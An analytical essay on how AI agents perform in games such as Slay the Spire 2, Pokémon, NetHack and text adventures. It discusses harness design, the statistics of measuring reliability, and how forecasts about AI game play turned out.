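Slay the Spire is a single-player card game about climbing a tower in three acts, each ending with a boss. The player chooses a route through fights, shops and other events. Each turn of a fight, the player draws five cards and has three units of energy for playing them. Some cards do damage and others block it. The game shows what each enemy is about to do, but not which cards will come next. After a fight the player can usually add a card to the deck, and any lost health carries over to the next fight. A player who dies starts again at the bottom. The sequel, released in March 2026, keeps these basics and adds new characters and cards, as ndwang (2026) explains in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*.

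Difficulty levels, called Ascensions, run from 0 to 10 in the sequel and from 0 to 20 in the first game. Mega Crit's *The Neowsletter* (2026) gives human win rates for the sequel of 16% at Ascension 0 and about 17% at Ascension 10. In the first game, the rates are 9% at Ascension 0 and 3% at Ascension 20. The sequel's highest level is harder than its lowest, but the win rates are similar because players unlock each level by winning at the one below, so the lowest level includes many beginners and only practised players reach the highest. A model that wins more than 16% of its runs at Ascension 0 does better than the average human attempt, but it may still be far worse than a practised player.

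### Six wins in ten

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play the sequel through text. Their harness wrote a new prompt for each decision instead of keeping a running conversation. Each prompt had up to five parts: fixed instructions, the current situation with the format for legal actions, rules for the cards and enemies involved, summaries of past runs, and strategic advice for that kind of situation. In a typical run, Gemini made about 67 strategic decisions, and the harness handled roughly 500 smaller ones with fixed rules or a faster model.

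The table shows the results at Ascension 0, all with the same character.

| What the harness supplied | Wins in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, with hints filtered out | 3 |
| Full prompt and a running note of the plan | 4 |
| The same, with advice written by people | 6 |
| The same, with advice filled into templates | 6 |
| Human-written advice and summaries of past runs | 6 |

The advice given to Gemini amounted to a strategy guide. It included instructions to avoid all damage in the first three ordinary fights and to use potions on bosses. A summary from past runs included a warning that one enemy becomes deadly after the third round. This kind of help is possible even when a new layout rules out a walkthrough.

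The rise from three wins to six could easily be luck. If the advice made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 37% of such experiments. Cheng and colleagues would have needed about 42 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. A typical run takes 80 minutes, so all 84 would take about 112 hours.

They also ran two open-source agents with the same Gemini model, and each lost all five of its runs. These agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every decision, and in one run the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. The long prompts may have hurt their play, but one agent also kept sending invalid actions, and neither used the same reasoning settings. Five losses are weak evidence, since an agent that wins 30% of its runs would lose five in a row 17% of the time. The gap in floors reached is stronger evidence, since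 the better of the two averaged floor 18, compared with floor 39 for Gemini with the basic prompt.

Cotra adds in Planned Obsolescence that the project's agents won none of 21 runs at Ascension 2. An agent with a 13% win rate would lose 21 runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so this suggests a steep drop in win rate from Ascension 0. But the figure probably doesn't cover every agent in the project. In a separate experiment, agents moved up a level after each win and retried after each loss. Those that revised their summaries and advice between runs got as far as attempting Ascensions 6 to 8, while the others stopped at 2 to 4. Cotra's 21 losses may come from an agent that got stuck at Ascension 2 and kept retrying.

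The climb is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent needs only one win per level. An agent that wins one run in five will pass a level after five runs on average. Some agents also had more runs than others, and may have climbed higher partly for that reason.

### The first game and the hardest setting

Newer models do much better at Slay the Spire. On SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, the leading models win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest (Ou and Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that six months earlier, models were struggling to win at all.

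Both figures are well above Mega Crit's averages for human players, but models have had the most chance to read about the first game. This is partly why Cotra chose the sequel for her forecast. In August, two months before the SpireClimb report, she believed Epoch's score on the first game was still far below a top human player's.

At Slay the Spire's hardest setting, models seem to plan badly around risk. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 struggled late in the game and died because they put safety first. This makes sense because dangerous fights give better rewards, and a player who avoids them keeps more health early on but reaches the last bosses with a weak deck. Cheng and colleagues may have encouraged the same fault by prompting Gemini to prefer a defensive move that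 loses no health to an aggressive one that loses a little.

Bad luck can't explain most of the losses, at least in the sequel. *AlphaDefect* (2026) presents a specialised system for that game. It wins 80% of its runs at Ascension 10, according to Kaneko (2026) in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*. Judging by its name, the system may play only one character, the Defect, but its win rate suggests that bad luck makes at most about a fifth of its runs unwinnable. Most specialised programs win far less often. The one in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) won 8.05% of 12,800 games at Ascension 10, averaged over all five characters.

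### What permanent loss does to a score

Suppose a run has 20 fights and the player has the same chance of surviving each one. The table compares a game where one loss ends the run with one where the player can retry a lost fight, roughly as in Pokémon.

| Chance of surviving each fight | Chance of finishing if one loss ends the run | Average number of fights to finish if the player can repeat losses |
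|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 90% | 20.1 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 20.5 |
| 92.3% | 20% | 21.7 |

When players can repeat lost fights, all three finish, and the weakest needs fewer than two extra fights on average. Without repeats, the strongest player wins more than four times as often as the weakest. A model can therefore finish Pokémon but lose most of its Slay the Spire runs, even if it makes individual decisions equally well in both. Claude got out of caves in Pokémon after weeks of wandering because it could keep trying, whereas a character's death in Slay the Spire ends the run.

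Real fights also affect each other. Health lost in one fight makes the next more dangerous, and a bad card stays in the deck. The decisive mistake may therefore come long before the death it causes, which makes it hard for a player to learn from a loss.

Permanent loss makes reliability easier to measure because runs end quickly. Ten runs of Slay the Spire take about 13 hours, so researchers can report a win rate, whereas the Pokémon streams usually produce a single success.

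### Learning from one attempt to the next

A player who keeps dying can still improve by learning from each run, but most of the Slay the Spire results don't test this. In the ten-run comparison, for example, Cheng and colleagues froze the advice and summaries so that nothing carried over from one run to the next.

Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which the player builds a deck and pursues objectives in a wilderness. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, July 2026) reported no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs, although the models could take notes and knew that only the last fifth would count. The models tried few kinds of deck and took on too much fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1 points of fatigue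 per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models were too reckless in this game, so excessive caution can't be a fixed trait of language models.

By autumn, newer models had begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) compares a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score without practice. Each score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21, in the better of two playthroughs. Practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives in one setting, and other leading models' scores by two or three. An outside audit in July had found that agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen better notes from more capable models, which is consistent with the gains, although it hasn't tested the notes separately.

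A higher score can also come from one discovery. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it worked out how to exploit a card that let it skip much of the game. The strategy was legitimate, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader skill.

### NetHack

In NetHack, the player also has to explore a map, a dungeon drawn in text characters. Each level is new, and most of it is hidden at first. Death is permanent, and a game can take thousands of steps.

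NetHack is one of several games in the BALROG benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the model receives a text description of its surroundings, its belongings and the actions it can take. The NetHack score runs from 0 to 100. It depends on the deepest dungeon level the model reaches, out of 50, and on its highest experience level (a measure of the character's strength), out of 30. BALROG averages the score over 5 to 25 runs.

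This scoring softens the effect of permanent loss. An agent keeps credit for the deepest level it reached even if it dies there right away, so running downstairs can earn points much faster than careful play. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost track of the map, taken a bad risk or not known what an item does.

In a hobby project on Rogue, an older game that inspired NetHack, small language models fell far behind a program written to play it. iwhalen's *Leaderboard* scores agents by the gold they collect in ten minutes. Rog-O-Matic, an old rule-based program, collected 923 in the best of its five runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash collected 23 in its best run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 collected 5. The time limit probably explains much of this gap, because a language model makes far fewer moves in ten minutes than a simple program. All the runs used a single dungeon, and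 iwhalen describes the methods as experimental.

### A room that turns

James gave his agents a map, so their failures are easier to trace. His adventure, which he describes in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, has ten rooms. The first main puzzle involves a rotating central room with only two openings. A player can walk between it and a neighbouring room only when an opening lines up with that room's doorway.

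1. The player finds a handle in one room and fits it to a crank in another.
2. Turning the crank turns the central room.
3. A diagram beside the crank shows a green or red marker for each compass direction. Green for south means that an opening now faces the room to the south.
4. The player walks to a room whose marker is green and enters the central room from there.

James tried models up to Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them struggled. Some mistook the diagram for the puzzle itself. Others thought the crank changed the exits of the room they were in. Those that connected the crank with the central room still misread the markers, and almost always thought green for south meant their own room had a new exit to the south.

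He then kept adding to the harness until it tracked a map and an inventory and made the model state a hypothesis, predict the result of an action, act, and revise the hypothesis. None of this helped much. The agents therefore couldn't connect an action in one place with a change in another, even though they had what they needed to keep track of the rooms.

Earlier models also failed to keep track of the map. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 published text adventures, with the full history in view but no tools. In one, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just used.

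James suggests that the training data may contain few examples of causes with distant effects. That wouldn't explain GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3, where stepping on a mark can change a symbol across the board. But the whole board is visible in ARC-AGI-3, while James's agents had to walk to another room to see what the crank had done. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same trouble with the out-of-sight barriers in Cinnabar Mansion. James could not get access to Claude Fable 5, so his results may not hold for newer models.

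He doesn't say how many trials he ran, and he reports no human attempts. People might misread the diagram too, and asking a few to play would show whether the puzzle is hard or just unclear. Some agents got through the central room by luck. A wrong turn of the crank only wastes time, so counting the agents that got through would have overstated how well they reasoned.

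## What the cases share and where they differ

James's agents struggled despite a lot of help, while Claude Fable 5 won a gym badge in Hu's FireRed run with only screenshots and its own notes. The amount of help doesn't determine how well an agent does, so we should compare which tasks the help handled for the agents.

Karten and colleagues compare harnesses by how they represent the game, what tools, memory and feedback they provide, and whether anyone trained the model for the game. The table below is organized by the jobs a player has to do. M means the model did the job, H means the harness or its developer did it, and M+H means they shared it. Seeing counts as H if the harness turned the world into text or data.

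| Case | Seeing | Records | Routes | Planning | Error recovery | Game known? | Mistakes reversible? | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, maze with a map that fills in | H | H | M | M | M | Rules only | Yes | About 13 per task | Always reached the goal |
| GPT-4.1, hidden grid with a program's lists | H | H | M | M+H | M | Rules only | Yes | 27 | 93% |
| GPT-5.2, unstable grid | H | M+H | M | M | M | Some rules | Partly | 50 per board size | 26–48% |
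| Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red | M+H | M | M+H | M | M | Yes | Mostly | 1 | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, Anthropic's run | M | Not published | M | M | Not published | Yes | Mostly | Not published | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, Hu's run | M | M | M | M | M | Yes | Mostly | 1 | First badge |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | H | M+H | M+H | M+H | M+H | Yes | Mostly | 2 | Finished |
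| Gemini 3 Flash, start of Emerald | M+H | M+H | H | M+H | M+H | Yes | Mostly | Several | First badge, 2 h 24 min on average |
| GPT-6 Astra, World of Warcraft | H | M | M+H | M | M | Yes | Mostly | 1 | Cleared the starting zone |
| Jev, Pokémon Red, Boyd's run | H | H | H | H | H | By its developer | Mostly | 1 | Finished |
| gpt-4.1-mini, Tower of Hanoi | H | M+H | None needed | H | H | Method supplied | No | 1 | No errors in 1,048,575 moves |
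| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Standard | H | M | M | M | M | No | Partly | 55 games | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | H | M+H | M | M | M | No | Partly | 55 games | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Slay the Spire 2 | H | H | M | M+H | M | Yes, with new layouts | No | 10 per setting | 3–6 wins |
| Models up to Claude Opus 4.8, James's adventure | H | H | M | M | M+H | No | Yes | Not reported | Struggled with the first main puzzle |

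The letters are crude. Claude and Gemini both shared route-finding with their harnesses, but a commenter on an early comparison of the two pointed out that Claude's tool could only reach places already on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a wall. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map, as long as the route stayed on explored ground.

Most of the rows differ in several columns at once, so the table can only suggest causes. In the two clearest exceptions, GPT-4.1 in the hidden grid and Astra in ARC-AGI-3, researchers mainly changed who kept the records, and the scores rose sharply. The evidence is therefore strongest for help with record-keeping.

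None of these cases clearly combines an unfamiliar game with mistakes that can't be undone. Tower of Hanoi penalizes every mistake, but the prompt contained the method. Slay the Spire 2 ends a run at the first death, but Gemini had the rules for the cards and enemies involved. The unstable grid comes closest, and the models did poorly there.

### Help that newer models can do without

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red without the critic model that Claude's harness had in 2025, and according to Anthropic, Fable 5 finished FireRed without state text. Better image recognition probably explains much of this, since state text mainly made up for misread screens.

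People use "vision-only" loosely, so claims of this kind need checking. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses. Some that were described as showing the model only the screen also read the player character's coordinates from the game's memory on every turn, and in one the screenshot never reached the model. Only one harness gave the model nothing but screenshots. That harness had no memory system, so its runs stopped after 100 turns.

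An Anthropic engineer, writing about agents that build software, says that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. Such help becomes unnecessary when the assumption goes out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish its work when its context window was nearly full. Anthropic had the harness clear the window and start afresh, but Opus 4.5 didn't rush in this way, so the resets had become "dead weight".

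The software engineer tested the principle more carefully than anyone has in Pokémon. The original harness had one agent each to plan, build and evaluate, and it divided the building into short stages. Cutting the harness back drastically made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 could work for over two hours without the division into stages. The evaluator was still useful on hard projects. For example, it found that the record button in a music program switched on and off but didn't record anything.

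The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task lies beyond what the model can reliably do alone. This conclusion rests on one person's judgment of a few builds, but it suggests that whether a model needs a critic depends on the task. Opus 4.7 might manage Pokémon Red without a critic and still benefit from one in a harder game.

Some parts of a harness serve purposes other than making up for a model's weaknesses. Mathiesen's pathfinder also kept costs down. In its post on harness design, Anthropic recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. The reason for this still holds with a more capable model, and may be stronger.

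Several recent cases don't fit a simple trend toward less help. Jev finished Pokémon Red in September 2026 with the most extensive harness of all, because Jev is a much more limited kind of model. Astra received no images in World of Warcraft, but that was the developer's choice and doesn't show whether Astra needed to avoid them. Opus 4.7 no longer had the critic but was given a zoom tool and stored screenshots. The engineer at Anthropic expects this pattern to continue, with useful additions moving to harder tasks as models improve.

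### Why the notes remain

Every long Pokémon run with a published method used notes, summaries or both, mostly because a whole run doesn't fit in a context window. A better model can select more useful information to keep, but something still has to store it.

MAKER needed no notes or summaries, because the next move in Tower of Hanoi depends only on the current position of the disks. A Pokémon player needs to know things that aren't on the screen, such as which caves are finished and what a character said yesterday.

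Other kinds of records may replace summaries. Anthropic warns that compaction irreversibly discards details before anyone can know which ones later turns will need. Its newer system also saves a full log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier parts of it. With a similar log in Pokémon, Opus 4.6 might have recovered its description of the Victory Road switch after deleting the note, though it would still have had to realise that the description was worth looking for.

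### A notebook or an engineer's map

Like a person with a notebook, a model that writes its own notes has to decide what matters and can write down something false. Everything in the notes comes from its own play or from what it already knew. A map read from the game's memory is always correct, but it reflects an engineer's decision that the player should know where the exits are. Hu said he didn't build fixed fields into the notes because choosing them would have meant deciding for Claude what was important. He did suggest some headings in the prompt, which shows how easily an engineer's judgement can influence the notes.

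The comparison with a person makes the notebook seem a little more reliable than it was. A person who reads a false note may remember what really happened, but once Hu's harness had cleared the history, Claude could check a note only against its own summary and the screen.

Compaction falls between the two kinds of help, because the harness usually decides when to summarise and the model decides what to keep.

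The model's work is harder to separate from the engineer's when models write their own tools, as Gemini did in its later Pokémon Blue run and Opus 5 did in ARC-AGI-3. Unlike a note, a script carries out a method without further thought from the model, but a model that works out the method and writes the script should get credit for it, as a person would. How much credit should depend on who noticed that the tool was needed and who supplied the facts it uses. By that standard, Gemini's scripts count as its own work, while the boulder agent of 2025 was largely Joel Zhang's idea. Astra's navigation program in World of Warcraft is partly its own work, because Astra wrote it but the server supplied the map.

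Models may also do worse on tests that forbid code than they would in ordinary use, where they can write it. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, the web-search test, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter the output of its own tools.

### Should help from the harness count?

Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) that Pokémon is a good test of a model only if the model can manage mostly by itself, without specialised tools. With too much help, the test measures the harness. He pointed out that a small neural network trained on Pokémon Red had already beaten the game, so finishing it wasn't impressive in itself. The runs were interesting because nobody had built these models to play it.

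Others who follow the runs reply that agents at work will always have a harness, and often a person helping them, so what a model can do alone matters little. One response is that we test people alone too. Law-school entrance exams allow very little help, even though lawyers have colleagues. A counterargument is that a model without a good harness is more like a person taking the exam with parts of their brain switched off.

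I think the brain comparison is right for some parts of a harness and wrong for others. It suits the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, which deletes the model's private reasoning after every action. It is wrong for an agent written specially for the boulder puzzles, because that agent has advance knowledge of the test built in.

Forecasting depends on whether the same help would be available on a task that nobody has prepared for. An agent could still have a notes file, compaction and the ability to run code, but not menus like Jev's, which took hundreds of changes to the harness for one game. A company that repeats one task thousands of times might be willing to pay for that work, in which case Boyd's result is relevant to it. But the result is weak evidence of how Jev would do on the company's next task.

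Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, want researchers to describe the harness and either use the same one for every model or vary it systematically. They argue that on long tasks, when the models are similarly capable, the harness often affects the score more than the choice of model does. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. The comparison favors their argument a little, because any six leading models will have similar scores, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own product for Claude.

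They split the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an interaction between the two, which is large when a harness helps some models more than others. Some figures they quote from a smaller coding test show why the interaction matters.

| | SWE-Agent harness | HAL Generalist harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 29% |
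| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The model averages are each 11 points from the overall mean of 40, and the harness averages are each 17 points from it. Squaring these distances gives variances of 121 and 289, so the harness accounts for about 70% of the variation. Claude still leads by 22 points in both harnesses, so the interaction between model and harness is zero. A large harness effect therefore needn't distort a comparison between models, provided both use the same harness. An interaction can distort it, and there is one in the wider data, since a third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points from the same change of harness. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that harnesses dominate, they attribute this interaction to the harness, but it depends equally on the models.

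Models can also perform very differently under the same harness. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that in Joel Zhang's Pokémon Crystal race, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges. This was only one race, and the claim that harnesses matter more than models may not apply to two models this unequal. But people who want to know how fast AI is improving usually compare an old model with a new one, so excluding such pairs leaves out the comparison that matters most to them.

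### One run at a time

Almost none of the long runs measures reliability, which requires repeated attempts under fixed conditions. The small grids and Slay the Spire 2 have repeated runs, but those games are short. The ARC-AGI-3 score is an average over 55 different games, so it doesn't show how often Astra would win the same game again.

One success in one attempt is very weak evidence of reliability. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent that finishes 5% of the time would still succeed in a single attempt one time in 20. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%, and 20 in 20 would rule out rates below 86%. These figures assume that nobody left out failed attempts, which readers can't check for Anthropic's FireRed run.

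Speeds from single runs are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Emerald several times with the same harness, and its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about a third of o3's steps, a difference of similar size. A full game may even out some of the luck, but we can't tell how much from one run of each model.

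Luck can also have the same effect as help. Opus 4.7 lacked the escape move Dig by chance, whereas The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that the developer of Gemini's harness deliberately limited the model's use of escape items. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw describes similar bad luck, when Gemini failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed.

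Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time new models would be out. That was reasonable in 2025 but is less convincing now. Ten runs as long as Opus 4.7's would take two weeks in parallel. Ten full games of FireRed with Fable 5 would cost very roughly $7,000 to $58,000, based on Hu's figures, while the ARC Prize Foundation spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each setting it tested with Astra. Twenty repeats of Hu's run to the first badge would cost about $1,300.

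Game researchers could copy the design of *When Agents Fail* (2026). Its main comparison combines each of three models with each of four harnesses and schedules four attempts per combination at every task in six agent benchmarks, with the same tool permissions, budgets and stopping rules. The total of 35,472 attempts implies 739 tasks. Four attempts are too few to establish an agent's reliability on a single task, since an agent with an 80% chance of success would succeed all four times in 41% of cases. Over hundreds of tasks, however, they give a good estimate of how often agents are consistent.

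Researchers who test models on Pokémon could save money by starting each run from a saved game at the entrance to a difficult area, such as Silph Co. or Victory Road. They would have to decide which notes to give the model, because a model that had played from the beginning would already have written its own.

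## Forecasts about game play and how they turned out

Several people gave dates or probabilities in advance for what models would do in these games. In 2025, forecasters were much too optimistic about how soon Claude would finish Pokémon, but they underestimated the chance that another model would finish first.

### Claude late, its rivals early

Manifold runs prediction markets that use play money. In mid-April 2025, the ten traders in its market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* put the chance at 41%. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue a few weeks later, and the market settled as "yes" on 12 June, apparently because o3 had finished Red.

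Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, estimated when Claude itself would finish. *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened there that March. On 3 July the median forecast was 13 July, and forecasters gave 4.9% to any date after 2025. They still gave a quarter of the probability to dates before 12 June, so some of them can't have updated their forecasts for weeks. Only five people had taken part. By the autumn there were eight, and the estimate on Metaculus was later than 31 December. Claude finished in May 2026, ten months after the July median.

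A viewer who followed the Metaculus questions later wrote that the 2025 forecast had clearly overestimated Claude's speed, partly because he had been sharing his own impressions with the other forecasters. He thought the 2026 forecast had done very well. The 2025 figures support his first judgment, but the only evidence for the second is another viewer's remark that, since February, forecasters had mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June. If that remark is accurate, the forecasters did well, but their question was easier because Claude had already reached Victory Road by then.

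Even the next badge was hard to predict. On 13 July 2025, traders in the market *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* gave Claude Opus 4 a 73% chance of winning a fourth badge. Three weeks later they put the chance at 37%, and Claude ended the run with three badges. Under the market's rules, every open answer became "no" if the game was reset, so traders had to guess when Anthropic would restart the stream as well as how Claude would play.

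The amount of help also mattered. In June 2025, when Gemini's first win was already public, traders gave only an 85% chance of a yes on *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*. The rules allowed general changes to the harness during a run but no help with a specific place where the model was stuck. Gemini's first run may have broken that rule, because Joel Zhang had told it to talk to one character twice. GPT-5 also finished Red before the year ended.

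The forecast dates were too early for Claude and too late for its rivals, for related reasons. Claude had to interpret the game's pixel art, while Gemini's harness let it avoid most of that work. So even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast models were improving at planning could have missed either date by months.

Claude had other weaknesses besides poor vision, though. *On getting unstuck* describes a model that slowly got better at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision until it was barely good enough to finish. That account doesn't make the date easier to predict, because a model that falls just short of solving a puzzle gets stuck and so looks much like one that is far from solving it.

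### Cotra's two game forecasts

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra listed tasks that she thought AI would be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game "at least as well as a typical ten year old". The AI had to do this without extra training for the game or a harness that did more "hand-holding" than Claude's.

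In her August scoring on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counted this as achieved, citing Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Opus 4.7 took 325 hours, which is hard to reconcile with "as well as a typical ten year old", so her judgment depends on Fable 5. Fable 5's FireRed run probably qualifies, but her figure of about 50 hours is unconfirmed, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic trained the model on the game.

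Cotra cares about games because they show whether an agent can improve within a few hours of play. She thinks the fairest way to compare an agent with a person is by how much computation each needs to reach the same level. She assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ per token for a leading model, and concludes that Claude learns the game significantly more efficiently. On her figures, 50 hours of a child's play takes as much computation as about 450 million tokens. Anthropic hasn't said how many tokens Fable 5 used. Opus 4 used about 100 million in roughly a day while fetching Flash, and at that rate 50 hours would take roughly 210 million. Claude would then need about half as much computation as the child, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computing power.

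Results since August make the 80% forecast look more likely to be right. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a run through the three-dimensional puzzle game that used 3,336 tool calls and $571 worth of tokens. The game paused while Astra thought, and the harness supplied the character's position along with screenshots. CozyBlaze, who conducted the run, says it shouldn't count as a benchmark.

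Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that Astra also won NetHack on 21 September. He believes it is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In January he was convinced that such a win would take a meticulously handmade harness, but Astra built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Because death in NetHack is permanent, one win in three attempts is stronger evidence of skill than one completed Pokémon game. However, Kenny calls the run "open book", and the material available to Astra included the game's source code.

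Cotra gave about a 20% chance to her harder game forecast, that a model would reach a win rate in Slay the Spire 2 "comparable to a top player". The model had to use a generic harness and could not have trained on guides to the game, but it could have some time to learn, as a person would. If it had trained on such guides, the test would move to a similarly complicated game released later. In August she restated the standard as a top player with 50 hours of experience. The January post doesn't specify a number of hours, and the new standard is easier to meet because a top player keeps improving after 50 hours.

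She judged in August that nobody had met even the easier bar, and that is probably still true. Epoch AI's more recent results are for the first game, and AlphaDefect is a specialised system. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that Astra has repeatedly beaten the hardest setting of Balatro, a card game that also depends heavily on luck. But its harness was made for Balatro, with Python tools for the arithmetic and a separate program that checked whether moves were legal. The bot's developer first said it won reliably, then conceded that "reliably" "might be a strong word".

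The ban on guides may make the forecast harder to settle as the year goes on. Slay the Spire 2 came out in March, so the newest models, which will probably play it best, are also the most likely to have text about it in their training data.

### Why an Atari game holds up a forecast about general AI

A widely quoted Metaculus question depends on a game from 1984. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and jumping past moving enemies. Under its earlier title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question had four criteria, chosen to connect the idea of general AI to established tests. The system must:

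- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms, using "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play"

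One unified system has to do all four. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress during a game. This requirement rules out a chatbot joined to a separate Atari program. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that learned Atari games, had met the spirit of the question by 2020, but neither could perform the other's tasks.

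The game criterion looked easier in 2018. The last estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017), before forecasting closed that year, was June 2019. In February 2026, Blockchain News relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the Atari game was the only one of the four criteria that AI systems had not met.

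The table gives the community median at several dates, taken from copies of the Metaculus question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The last column gives the range that contains half of the forecast probability.

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
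| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not shown |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

From August 2025 to June 2026, while models were improving quickly, the median forecast date on Metaculus moved 14 months later. It then came forward to within two months of where it had been in early 2025. An even earlier median, 18 October 2025, has already passed. That was the forecast when a Manifold user opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, where one trader bet "no" specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

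The forecast for a narrower question about the same game also moved later. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, which allows less than 30 minutes of play, was July 2025. By May 2025, the forecast was January 2026.

No public report shows a general-purpose model exploring all 24 rooms under these conditions. Fable 5's FireRed run suggests that a model might be close to doing so, but Pokémon waits for the player's input, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. A harness could pause the game between presses, as the Portal harness did, and the criterion seems to allow this because it counts only hours of play. The Portal run wouldn't have met the criterion, though, because Astra received the character's position as well as the picture.

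The rules leave other gaps. They limit how many SAT exams a model may train on but not how many guides to the game, so a model could learn the map before playing. They also let a developer give a "confident credible statement" instead of a demonstration. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chooses would vote, and the answer would be the date when the system's abilities first became public, even if that date had passed.

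Some forecasters think that without the game, the question would be far from measuring general AI. Others reply that people are forecasting only these particular tests. I think both points are fair, but the second matters more to anyone quoting the median, because the median partly reflects when someone will choose to run a 1984 game.

### "30%–50% faster"

Cotra's two game forecasts belong to a set of ten. The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August 2026.

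| Category | Task at about 80% | Verdict | Task at about 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story | Not yet, but on track | Festival-quality film over ten minutes long | Not yet |
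| Game design | Two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Ten-hour game as good as her favourites | Not met |
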